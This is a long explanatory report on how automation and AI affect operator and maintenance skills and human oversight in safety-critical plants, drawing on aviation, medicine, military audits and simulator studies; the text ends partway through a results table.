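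The pilots did worse at navigation. They had to find their way using radio beacons instead of the computer, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Nearly all remembered how to operate the equipment, but they struggled to keep track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error, and three descended below the minimum altitude on the chart.

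The researchers then disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and introduced faults. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters. All five drifted off their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such failures in their airline's training did no better than the others.

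Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that people keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but with 16 pilots and a single session, it is just as possible that inattentive people simply make more mistakes. The study showed that some skills were weak but did not measure a decline, because it had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft.

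This evidence comes from aviation and applies only partly to control rooms. Pilots fly by hand using continuous small movements, while a console operator types in a valve setting and waits, sometimes for minutes, for the effect. Most of what operators call manual control is therefore judgement about how far to move something and when, which looks more like the skills the pilots had trouble with than the ones they kept.

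### Air France 447

The loss of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 is the accident most often cited as an example of the out-of-the-loop problem. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

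France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, said in its 2012 final report that neither copilot had received any training at high altitude in flying the aircraft by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. It listed this among the factors behind the crew's actions, along with their surprise at the event, a breakdown in teamwork and a cockpit that did not clearly show that the airspeed readings disagreed. It also said the wider industry had not noticed that other crews were repeatedly failing to apply the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

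The accident is good evidence that a professional crew can fail to cope with a sudden handover from the autopilot, and that training has to cover the conditions in which the handover will happen. It is weak evidence for skill decay, although people often use it that way. Skills can decay only if they were taught in the first place, and the BEA did not conclude that the pilots had once had the skills they needed and lost them by relying on the autopilot.

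Casner and colleagues simulated a similar failure by blocking the system that supplies all the airspeed readings. Fifteen of the 16 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off. Fourteen correctly responded by lowering the nose, but half of the pilots set off the warning four or more times before they resolved the problem.

### When automation fails in experiments

If Bainbridge is right, people with more automation should do better while it works and worse when it stops. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the farther it falls. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by the psychologist Linda Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improved with more automation and −1 if it always got worse.

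The average was +0.51 for routine work. It was −0.34 for the nine experiments in which the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves, and five of those nine showed a decline. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average of −0.29.

The damage seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across that boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. If this holds for plants, the type of AI matters a great deal. A forecast that steam pressure will dip leaves the operator at Port Arthur to decide which equipment to cut off, whereas guidance on which response worked last time partly automates that decision. But the individual results show that only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is fragile.

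The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. They did not find the trade-off. In a separate exchange, they argue that complex plants differ from simple systems in kind, not just in degree, which would make laboratory results a poor guide to complex plants.

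Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) that the simulator study had not properly tested the effect. The meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, so neither side can settle the matter for control rooms. One simulator study without the effect does not show that experienced crews are immune, but it does make it unsafe to apply a number from experiments on students to a nuclear plant.

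### Doctors with and without AI

None of the automation in these studies was the kind of AI that plants now buy. The closest evidence on such AI comes from medicine, where doctors use image-recognition software during colonoscopies to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The clinics then used it or not depending on the date, so the researchers could see how doctors who were used to it performed without it.

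A study compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI assistance in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years of experience.

This study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation, other changes in the mix of patients or a trend already under way could still explain it. However, the doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate as before.

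It is also doubtful that the doctors had lost a skill. They still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and three months is a short time to forget something they had done for decades. They may instead have searched less carefully after getting used to software that pointed things out. A plant crew that checks less carefully for the same reason would need new habits more than refresher training.

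A newer trial partly supports this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway no longer had it. But the trial had only six experienced doctors, so it could have missed a moderate decline, and it counted polyps by size instead of confirming adenomas in a laboratory.

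A doctor who performs colonoscopies searches for growths many times a week, with or without AI, while a plant's control room operator may go years without facing a particular emergency. Any effect the software has on the operator's skills therefore has much longer to develop before those skills are needed.

### Staff who never learned to work without it

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A new recruit at Yokkaichi starts without knowing how to hold the level by hand and never learns unless the plant arranges for it.

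Operators who never learned manual operation present a different problem from skill decay, and refresher training does not solve it. Somebody who once knew a task usually relearns it faster than a beginner learns it. A beginner also has no memory of normal manual operation to compare a strange valve movement with. Casner and colleagues say their reassuring result on hand flying might not hold if airlines reduced pilots' initial training in those skills. The experienced people who could teach recruits are now nearing retirement.

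The evidence so far comes from medicine and is more encouraging than the theory. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and those who had learned without it. Those trained with AI did better in their later independent work, but the study included only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software and did no worse afterwards than before. However, each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they had already learned to work without AI.

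The software in these clinics draws a box around a suspected polyp, and the doctor looks at it and decides. A trainee sees an example and an answer every time, which is a good way to learn. Closed-loop control software, which moves a valve itself, gives a trainee very little to learn from unless somebody explains the move. Decision support might therefore teach new operators something, while closed-loop control would leave them with less experience than the people they replace. No study has yet tested this by following a group of recruits through an AI-controlled plant.

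### Safer overall, worse at taking over

Automation can weaken operators' skills and still make dangerous work safer. Airline flying became far safer over the decades when airlines automated their cockpits, although better engines, weather information and training also helped. In laboratory studies, more automation generally improves routine performance. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. Part of Bainbridge's argument is that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator.

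Automation can reduce the total number of accidents even if it makes operators worse at taking over. Suppose a crew working by hand meets 100 upsets a year and mishandles two of them. The plant then installs automation that handles 95, leaving the crew with the five hardest. Because these are harder and the crew is out of practice, it now mishandles one in ten, five times its old rate. That is one mishandled upset every two years, down from two a year. The remaining failures would have to be more than four times as harmful to outweigh the gain.

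In a safety-critical operation, the upsets that automation can't handle are often the severe ones. Automation can also cause upsets, which the example leaves out. Even where the plant is safer than before, every remaining failure in the example happens when the crew takes over from the automation. If practice halved the crew's error rate, the plant would have one failure every four years, whereas better automation of routine upsets would not change the failure rate.

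An improved safety record is weak evidence that a crew needs less training. When operators rarely have to take over from the automation, the plant has few chances to find out how well they would cope.

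## How AI changes maintenance work

Closed-loop control takes over work that operators used to do, but fault-prediction models leave mechanics with nearly all of their work. Mechanics still have to isolate a pump, open it and change the bearing, so they keep using their hand skills. AI changes how a plant decides which machine to open and, more recently, how staff find out what to do once it is open. Both changes affect diagnosis, a skill that needs regular practice.

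### From sensor to repair

A cooling-water pump may have a vibration sensor on its bearing housing that sends readings to a server, along with the pump's speed, flow and temperature. An instrument technician has to know whether the readings reflect the pump's condition, because a loose sensor can produce readings much like those from a worn bearing. If nobody can tell the difference, the plant may strip down a healthy pump. Bad sensors can also cost a plant money directly. The analyst firm Verdantix reports in *Nuclear's Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI* that AI at the Limerick nuclear station in Pennsylvania flagged miscalibrated sensors before they caused costly power reductions. It also gives projected savings of $80 million over three years across the owner's whole fleet.

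The model compares the pump's readings with those it predicts for a healthy pump at the same speed and load, and produces a score. In many systems the score measures how unusual the readings are, not the probability of a breakdown, and it may not identify the fault. An engineer needs to know which operating conditions the model was trained on. If the operators have started running the pump at a new flow rate, that alone may raise the score, and an engineer who hasn't heard about the change will look for a fault that doesn't exist.

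The software issues an alert when a machine's score exceeds a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but produces more false alerts. A data scientist can calculate the error rates at each setting, but only someone who knows the plant can decide which errors the plant can tolerate. A missed fault matters little on a pump with a working standby but a great deal on a compressor full of flammable gas. A plant that accepts the supplier's default may end up using the same threshold for both.

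A planner then turns the alert into a work order, which lists the job, parts and date. The planner needs to know how long the pump can safely wait and whether the store has a bearing. Treating every alert as urgent takes mechanics away from more important jobs, but some pumps will fail if every repair waits until the next shutdown.

The mechanic who inspects the pump should use something other than the sensor that triggered the alert, such as a handheld vibration meter or an oil sample. Recognising early wear takes experience, and a mechanic who expects obvious damage may report "no fault found" when the alert was correct but early.

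Next, an engineer or supervisor decides whether to replace the bearing, watch it more closely or leave it alone. They need to know how quickly this kind of fault develops and how losing the pump would affect the rest of the plant. Replacing a good bearing as a precaution is also risky, because mechanics can get hurt opening the machine or introduce a new fault when they put it back together.

The last step is feedback to the people who maintain the model. If the mechanic writes only "bearing replaced", they can't tell a fault caught in time from a false alarm, since the pump kept running either way. Somebody has to examine the old bearing and record its condition. Without that information, a model can keep making the same mistake for years. The US Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found this step missing in the armed forces, which had no standard way to distinguish parts removed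 because of a forecast from parts removed for other reasons.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a site has 1,000 machines, and 10 of them develop a fault in a month. The model catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy machines. That gives 9 true alerts and, from the 990 healthy machines, about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the alerts point to an actual fault.

Although the model's error rates are low, most of its alerts are false because healthy machines outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1. The model is still useful because an alert raises the chance that a machine is faulty from 1% to 15%, and for a machine without an alert the chance falls to about 0.1%.

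The mechanics inspect six or seven machines on average to find one fault. If each inspection takes two hours, the month's alerts use up nearly 120 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time. A mechanic who dismissed every alert without inspecting the machine would be right 85% of the time but would miss nine faults. The false alerts probably won't be spread evenly across machines. A pump that runs at an odd speed may trigger a false alert every month until the crew stops checking it, and then nobody will notice a real fault.

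Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but also causes the system to miss more faults. If a stricter setting flags 0.5% of healthy machines but catches only 60% of faults, the site gets 6 true alerts and 5 false ones a month. That is much more manageable, but the site misses 4 faults a month instead of 1.

The alternative is to have people sort the alerts. Suppose an experienced mechanic recognises 90% of the real faults among the flagged machines and dismisses 90% of the false alerts. The mechanic then sends about 8 real faults and 5 false ones for repair, so 62% of the repairs are necessary. A newcomer who judges correctly 60% of the time sends about 5 real faults and 20 false ones, and leaves nearly four of the correctly flagged machines unrepaired. The newcomer lacks knowledge of the particular machine, such as how a pump sounds at a given load and how it behaved last winter.

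The calculations assume that the mechanic's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If both rely on the same loose sensor, both will be wrong, so inspecting the machine is a better check than reviewing the same chart again.

Some users report far better figures. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, notes that private companies often use predictive maintenance. It cites one airline's claim that more than 95% of its alerts are valid, and another company's estimate of 30–50% fewer disruptions. To reach 95% in the example while still catching nine faults, the model could raise only about one false alert every two months. That may be possible on aircraft, because an airline flies many nearly identical machines and can use a fault on one to learn how to recognise it on the next. A refinery's pumps vary much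 more. The airline may also have set a high alert threshold, in which case the 95% figure would not reflect the faults that went undetected.

### Sensors without decisions

Some of the best independent evidence on predictive maintenance comes from government audits of the US armed forces. The Department of Defense issued its first predictive maintenance policy in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the services had not fully implemented predictive maintenance on any weapon system, although they had plenty of equipment for it. The Army had fitted the technology to all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters, but no Army aircraft regularly used the forecasts to replace parts or postpone scheduled work. Some officials still considered the method somewhat experimental.

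The services had built the early steps of the chain but had not reached the decision. Skills were part of the reason. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that officials had not developed training suited to the different levels of the maintenance workforce. It also cited inaccurate data and algorithms, limited funding and a habit of running equipment until it failed. Supply rules were another obstacle, since units were used to ordering a part after the old one broke, and a forecast is of little use if the mechanic can't get the part.

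Army and Navy officials gave examples in which a forecast may have prevented an accident on an Apache helicopter or an F/A-18 fighter. But GAO reported that the services generally had no measures for judging the forecasts' results. It made eight recommendations on measuring and monitoring those results. As of January 2026, only the Navy had carried out its two, and the other six were still open.

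A refinery pump should be an easier case than a tank because it stays in one place, runs steadily, and usually has the same crew looking after it. But a plant that measures progress by counting sensors or models could repeat the Army's mistake of assuming that somebody acts on the alerts.

### NIVA and other assistants

Mechanics and engineers also spend a lot of time looking things up. Maureen Zawalick, an executive at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, estimates that its staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures (The Markup, *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used*, 2025). That is equivalent to seven or eight full-time jobs. The plant installed a search tool from Atomic Canyon, a Californian startup. Zawalick calls the tool a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker".

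In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched NIVA (Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant), a version for the whole US nuclear fleet. Three industry bodies helped develop it: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards for plants, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, NIVA has two parts. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant finds reports of past events at other plants.

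NIVA uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The search model, trained on 53 million pages from the US nuclear regulator, matches passages by meaning as well as wording. A mechanic who asks about a pump that "cuts out after starting" could therefore find a report of a "trip on low suction pressure". Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* reports that NIVA also searches private industry material, such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment.

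The project was first called the Nuclear Industry Large Language Model. Slider and Voelsing (2025), in *Nuclear Industry Use of AI*, planned to start testing it in the last quarter of 2025. INPO sponsored the work, EPRI managed it, and the pilot lasted six months. Early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. A third assistant, for troubleshooting, has been delayed. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, scheduled it for the second quarter of 2026, but at the August launch Atomic Canyon was still developing it and hoped to start a pilot later in the year.

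Six months of use should have shown how often the answers were right and how much time they saved, but neither World Nuclear News nor Axios reports these figures. Nuclear Engineering International says testing at Diablo Canyon "proved" that the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but it doesn't give an error rate or describe the test. EPRI has published one result for a different tool, which answers questions about dismantling old reactors. In early tests, that tool got 80% of the questions right or partly right (Czeszumska, 2026, *AI in Action*), but the share that was only partly right is unknown.

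Nuclear operators are adopting AI despite the lack of published results. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article which says that AI has been available to nearly all of the 94 US reactors this year and that most have used it. The AI available includes products from Nuclearn, a competitor. Some operators also have their own tools. Southern Nuclear's maintenance teams use an AI agent to find past events when they troubleshoot equipment and prepare work packages, according to the American Nuclear Society's *AI at work*. The consultancy ScottMadden says of the industry that "measurable operating value is still emerging".

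IEEE Spectrum reports that NIVA and Nuclearn's models are not used in plant operations. They have no connection to the controls, but a mechanic who looks up a torque setting and gets a wrong answer can still apply it to the equipment.

### What users have to check

NIVA's answers include citations, and Atomic Canyon expects users to check them. Any careful reader can do the most basic check, which is to open the cited page and see whether it supports the answer. The user also has to know whether the document is current and whether it applies to a specific pump, which the plant may have modified years ago. Even a correct answer with a correct citation may omit a second document that contradicts the first, and only someone who already knows roughly what the answer should contain is likely to notice.

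Out-of-date documents are a common problem in maintenance. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* reports that a lack of current technical data or drawings affected all 18 types of military ground vehicle it reviewed. An AI assistant that searches an old drawing will give an outdated answer, even though its citation is correct.

The troubleshooting assistant's advice will be harder to check. Nuclear Engineering International expects the assistant to suggest possible failure points and guide staff step by step, with citations so that engineers can "instantly verify" the advice against plant records. But if the assistant suggests why a pump failed, the records can only confirm that a similar pump once failed that way. To find out whether this one did, someone has to know which measurement would distinguish between the possible causes, and then take it.

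EPRI already offers its members a test version of a similar tool, TroubleBot. The user describes the problem and can upload drawings or manuals, and the tool produces a table of supporting and refuting evidence with page references, as Czeszumska shows. This is better than a single confident answer because an engineer can see the evidence against a likely cause before ordering parts. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) shows the need for this. It cites earlier studies, including work on software, in which language models gave convincing but wrong technical answers and had trouble when several things were wrong at once. Laptops and software differ from reactor pumps, but multiple faults are also fairly common in old plants.

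### Recording what experts know

Plants hope that tools like these will also preserve the knowledge of workers who are about to retire. In an EPRI oral history project, an experienced worker talks into a phone app, and software transcribes the recording, removes the names and stores the content in a database. According to Czeszumska, other staff can then search the database by equipment, incident or type of plant.

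Much of what experts know is easy to record and worth keeping, such as why the plant replaced a valve in 1998 or which pump floods if someone opens the drain too quickly. For rare failures, a good database should do better than any one expert. A mechanic may see a particular fault once in 30 years, while the records of the US fleet could contain dozens of cases.

Other knowledge is harder to capture because experts don't use it as statements. Someone who can hear that a bearing is going bad can say so, but that doesn't teach the listener to hear it. Experts may also leave out what seems obvious to them, and an interviewer who doesn't know the equipment won't know what to ask. Removing speakers' names makes people more willing to admit mistakes, but readers then can't judge how experienced a speaker was or phone to ask what they meant.

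Recorded knowledge is also useful only to someone who recognises when it applies. To find the right case, a junior mechanic has to notice the relevant symptom and describe it well enough for the search to work. Junior mechanics can learn from a recording what to look for, but, as Bainbridge argued about operators, they develop working knowledge only by using it.

Richard Vilim, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, works on PRO-AID, a tool that diagnoses faults from plant data and physics-based models and uses a language model to explain them. In Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, he says that a plant won't need to replace everyone who retires if a machine takes over some lower-level tasks. He also expects PRO-AID to help train the workforce, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*.

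Those two hopes partly conflict. Juniors learn diagnosis on the simple faults, so a plant that gives those faults to a machine and hires fewer juniors may have nobody ready for the difficult ones in ten years. Trainees could still learn well from PRO-AID if they have to work out the fault before reading its explanation.

### Whether juniors still learn diagnosis

An assistant seems to speed up newer staff the most. The consultancy BCG says that maintenance technicians at a large European rail operator became more efficient within a month of getting headsets that display procedures and connect them to remote experts. Experienced workers improved by 20% and newer ones by nearly 30%. BCG is describing its own product, and the figures measure only work done with the headset on. A newer technician who follows instructions well may appear to be good at diagnosis but struggle with a fault that the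 instructions don't fit.

There is very little direct evidence on learning. *WIP* (2026), a work-in-progress paper on using a language model to debug electronics, followed a single student. The model misunderstood his physical circuit and he had to keep correcting it, which, the paper argues, helped to keep him in charge of the diagnosis. The study recorded how long he took and how confident he felt, but did not test what he could do alone afterwards. If the argument is right, a better model would leave the student doing less of the thinking, because it would need fewer corrections.

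The encouraging colonoscopy results for less experienced doctors are only limited reassurance for maintenance, because the doctors using that software still made the judgement themselves. A troubleshooting assistant lists the possible causes and the order in which to test them, which is most of what a junior mechanic needs to learn.

### Effects on time, downtime and skills

Field evidence on repair times and errors is scarce, and some published tests are very small. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Task Automation in Manufacturing Services* (2025) used 15 customer incidents from machinery service. In one test, the researchers put typing errors into 15 reply emails and asked an older OpenAI model to correct them. It removed all 25 errors from the first email. This is useful to a busy service desk, but the test did not measure whether the machines were repaired.

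A larger, independent survey found modest time savings. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) asked a representative sample of American workers how much longer their work would have taken without generative AI. In installation, maintenance and repair jobs, the reported saving in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.5% of all working hours, or about 36 minutes in a 40-hour week. It was 2.0% in late 2024, so there is no sign of growth. The figures rely on workers' own estimates and count people who don't use AI as saving nothing. They cover every kind of repair job, most of them outside safety-critical plants, and leave out fault prediction by other kinds of AI.

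The most quoted recent figures on downtime come from a survey of 2,234 maintenance and operations leaders in the United States and Canada by MaintainX, which sells maintenance software. *AI Goes Mainstream on the Factory Floor* (Turlica, 2026), written by the company's chief executive, presents the results. In the survey, 58% of teams already used AI, and three quarters of those reported a measurable return within six months. Yet 79% of all teams said that unplanned downtime had stayed the same or risen over the past year.

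These results are consistent only if much of the return came from something other than reduced downtime. Teams that used AI and reported a quick return make up about 44% of the sample, but at most 21% of the sample had less downtime. So at least about half of the teams reporting a quick return saw no reduction. They may have saved time on paperwork or scheduling. The survey can't show whether AI reduced downtime for the others, because Turlica doesn't compare users with non-users. He says that companies adopting a "modern platform" cut unplanned downtime by 27% in the first year, but his company sells one, and companies that buy new software often reorganise their maintenance at the same time.

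Turlica calls the shortage of skilled labour, rather than technology, "the binding constraint". His survey doesn't test that claim, but some of the answers are consistent with it. Half of the teams spend less than 40% of their time on planned work, which leaves little time to inspect dozens of machines that are probably healthy. The most common plan for reducing downtime was better or more frequent training, chosen by 42%, while hiring more technicians ranked fifth.

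Ultimo, another maintenance software vendor, asked directly about AI skills in a survey of just over 200 maintenance professionals. Knowles (2025) reports in *Half of firms lack AI expertise despite rising interest in EAM tech* that 49% said they lacked the in-house expertise to implement tools such as AI. Ultimo markets AI features that need no in-house model development, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. The question was also about implementing AI, which is a different skill from telling which nine of the month's 59 alerts are real.

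## How human oversight depends on competence

Plants count on operators for human oversight, which means monitoring an AI system, judging its output, and overriding or stopping it when necessary. The value of this safeguard depends on how often a crew would catch a mistake. Unlike a mechanic, who can go and inspect the pump when an alert seems wrong, a console operator who doubts an AI recommendation usually has only the screens, a radio and a few minutes to check it.

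### Four steps to catching an error

Suppose an AI system advises the operator to cut off steam to the wrong unit. To catch the error, the operator has to be paying attention, notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act in time with the authority to do so. The chance of a catch is the product of four conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the operator managed the steps before it (the vertical bar means "given"):

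P(catch) = P(attention) × P(noticing | attention) × P(diagnosis | noticing) × P(timely action | diagnosis)

Values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, invented for illustration, are each fairly high, but their product is 0.52, so the crew would catch only about 52% of errors. A crew with 0.95 at every step would catch about 81%. If the AI makes ten wrong recommendations a year, the first crew would miss an average of 4.8 and the second 1.9. A missed error does not always cause harm, because a later alarm may give the crew another chance to catch it, or an interlock may shut down the equipment.

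Crews can sometimes skip the diagnosis. An operator who only suspects that the AI is misbehaving can switch it off, as the Yokkaichi crew kept asking to do. Without the diagnosis step, the weaker crew would catch 65% of errors. Switching the AI off works only if the crew can then run the equipment by hand. It doesn't help an operator who has minutes to choose which unit loses its steam, because the operator still has to make that choice without the AI's advice.

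Two people looking at the same screen tend to miss the same things, so adding a second person helps less than it would if their chances of catching an error were independent. If each had an independent 52% chance, together they would catch 77% of errors. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper on nuclear regulation, cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

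### What training can raise

| Step | What training can add | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Paying attention | Little, apart from good habits | Workload, length of the watch, staffing |
| Noticing | Knowledge of how the plant normally behaves and where the AI tends to fail | Displays, and readings that don't come from the AI's own sensors |
| Diagnosis | Knowledge of the process, practice with faults | Access to data, colleagues and field operators |
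| Timely action | Rehearsed responses and the confidence to use them | Warning time, clear authority, an override that is easy to reach |

Training mainly improves noticing and diagnosis. In the example, raising both to 0.95 and leaving the other steps at 0.9 would lift the catch rate from 52% to 73%. Using better staffing and clearer authority to raise only attention and timely action to 0.95 would instead lift it to 58%. Training does more here because noticing and diagnosis started lower. If warnings at a plant come so late that the operator has a 30% chance of acting in time, no amount of training could raise the catch rate above 30%.

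*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the task similarly. In its framework, which draws on computing, psychology and law, overseers need to have the right information, detect the relevant cues and interpret them correctly. They then need to be able to act and to have a workable intervention available. Training is one of the supports listed for detecting and interpreting cues. The availability of information depends on the system's design, and an overseer's ability to act depends on authority and willingness as well as skill.

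Sterz and colleagues give another list of what an effective overseer needs: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which rules out someone who is exhausted or drunk), and the intention to do the job properly. Training directly supplies only the knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites this list and shows that knowledge helps little without time. Participants with expertise in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Marking exams is very different from running a refinery, but an operator in an alarm flood also has more to check than time to check it.

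### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or its lack of warnings, despite contrary evidence. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, as a coker operator would by cutting steam to the wrong unit on the AI's recommendation although the gauges pointed elsewhere. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as the operator would by ignoring falling steam pressure because no forecast had appeared.

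People are tempted to rely on the absence of an alert because it is usually good evidence that nothing is wrong. In the maintenance example, a machine without an alert had only about a 0.1% chance of a fault, but a mechanic who never checked those machines would still miss one fault every month.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested for errors of commission in a process-control task. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system, which kept the oxygen, pressure and temperature of a space capsule within range. When something broke, participants had to find the cause and order the right repair. One group of 14 worked unaided. The other three groups of 14 had a computer aid that diagnosed the fault and, depending on the group, also listed the necessary actions or carried them out once the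 participant agreed. The researchers told these groups that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the next one. Of the 42 people using it, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 unaided participants identified it correctly. The share who followed the wrong diagnosis ranged from 36% to 50% across the three kinds of aid, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

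How these 18 people went wrong matters for training. Seven had not looked at all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened every one and still accepted the diagnosis, so they either didn't take in what they saw or explained it away. Participants who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual. A rule requiring operators to check the data would not have helped the 11 who had opened every reading, and a log of the screens they opened would have shown a proper check.

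Manzey and colleagues cite earlier studies with much the same task in which the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75%, compared with the 43% reported above. All of the participants had only just learned to run the plant.

The aid was still useful overall. Participants with it diagnosed nearly all the other faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. On these figures, the aid would have to misdiagnose roughly one fault in five before people did better without it. That estimate treats all wrong diagnoses as equally harmful and assumes that people wouldn't check more carefully if the aid failed more often. A plant could therefore have good reason to install such an aid and still be poorly prepared for when it is wrong.

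### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The more reliable an AI is, the less often checking its output finds an error. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes. If the AI is wrong one time in 20, a careful operator finds an error for every 100 minutes of checking. If it is wrong one time in 1,000, the operator finds one for every 83 hours. People learn that checking is usually a waste of time and stop doing it, which Stein calls learned carelessness. They also get little practice at recognising AI errors.

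As with other automation, the total number of missed errors can still fall when a more reliable AI makes the crew less careful. A crew that catches 52% of ten AI errors a year misses 4.8. If the AI made only two errors a year, a careless crew that caught 20% of them would miss 1.6. But a safety assessment that still assumed a 52% catch rate would underestimate how many errors the crew misses.

Small inconveniences also discourage people from correcting AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Control room operators would presumably try harder, because their mistakes have more serious consequences. Even so, moving an override button to make it easier to use costs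 less than retraining five shifts of operators.

The evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, cites some research in which people under time pressure relied on automation more and some in which they relied on it less. So a console operator with ten minutes to decide is not necessarily more prone to the bias than an engineer with a week.

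### Experiments in a simulated control room

The Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems project, funded by the European Union, tested newer AI advice in a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the main experiment. Its 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, and the analysis covers 87 of them.

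The researchers divided the participants into four groups with increasing support. The baseline group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second group had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI system that detected faults early, warned of the consequences and gave a short list of steps suited to the situation.

Everyone faced the same three upsets. In the simplest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed. In the next, the tank's nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. The hardest began with a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms. The operator could not fix the fault from the control room and had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator dealt with it.

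In the two easier upsets, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone, and set off fewer alarms. When the nitrogen failed, the AI group also made more accurate adjustments, and the consequences were less serious. In the alarm flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but had no other clear advantage.

The researchers then used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of getting through the alarm flood:

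| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 0.36 | 0.43 |
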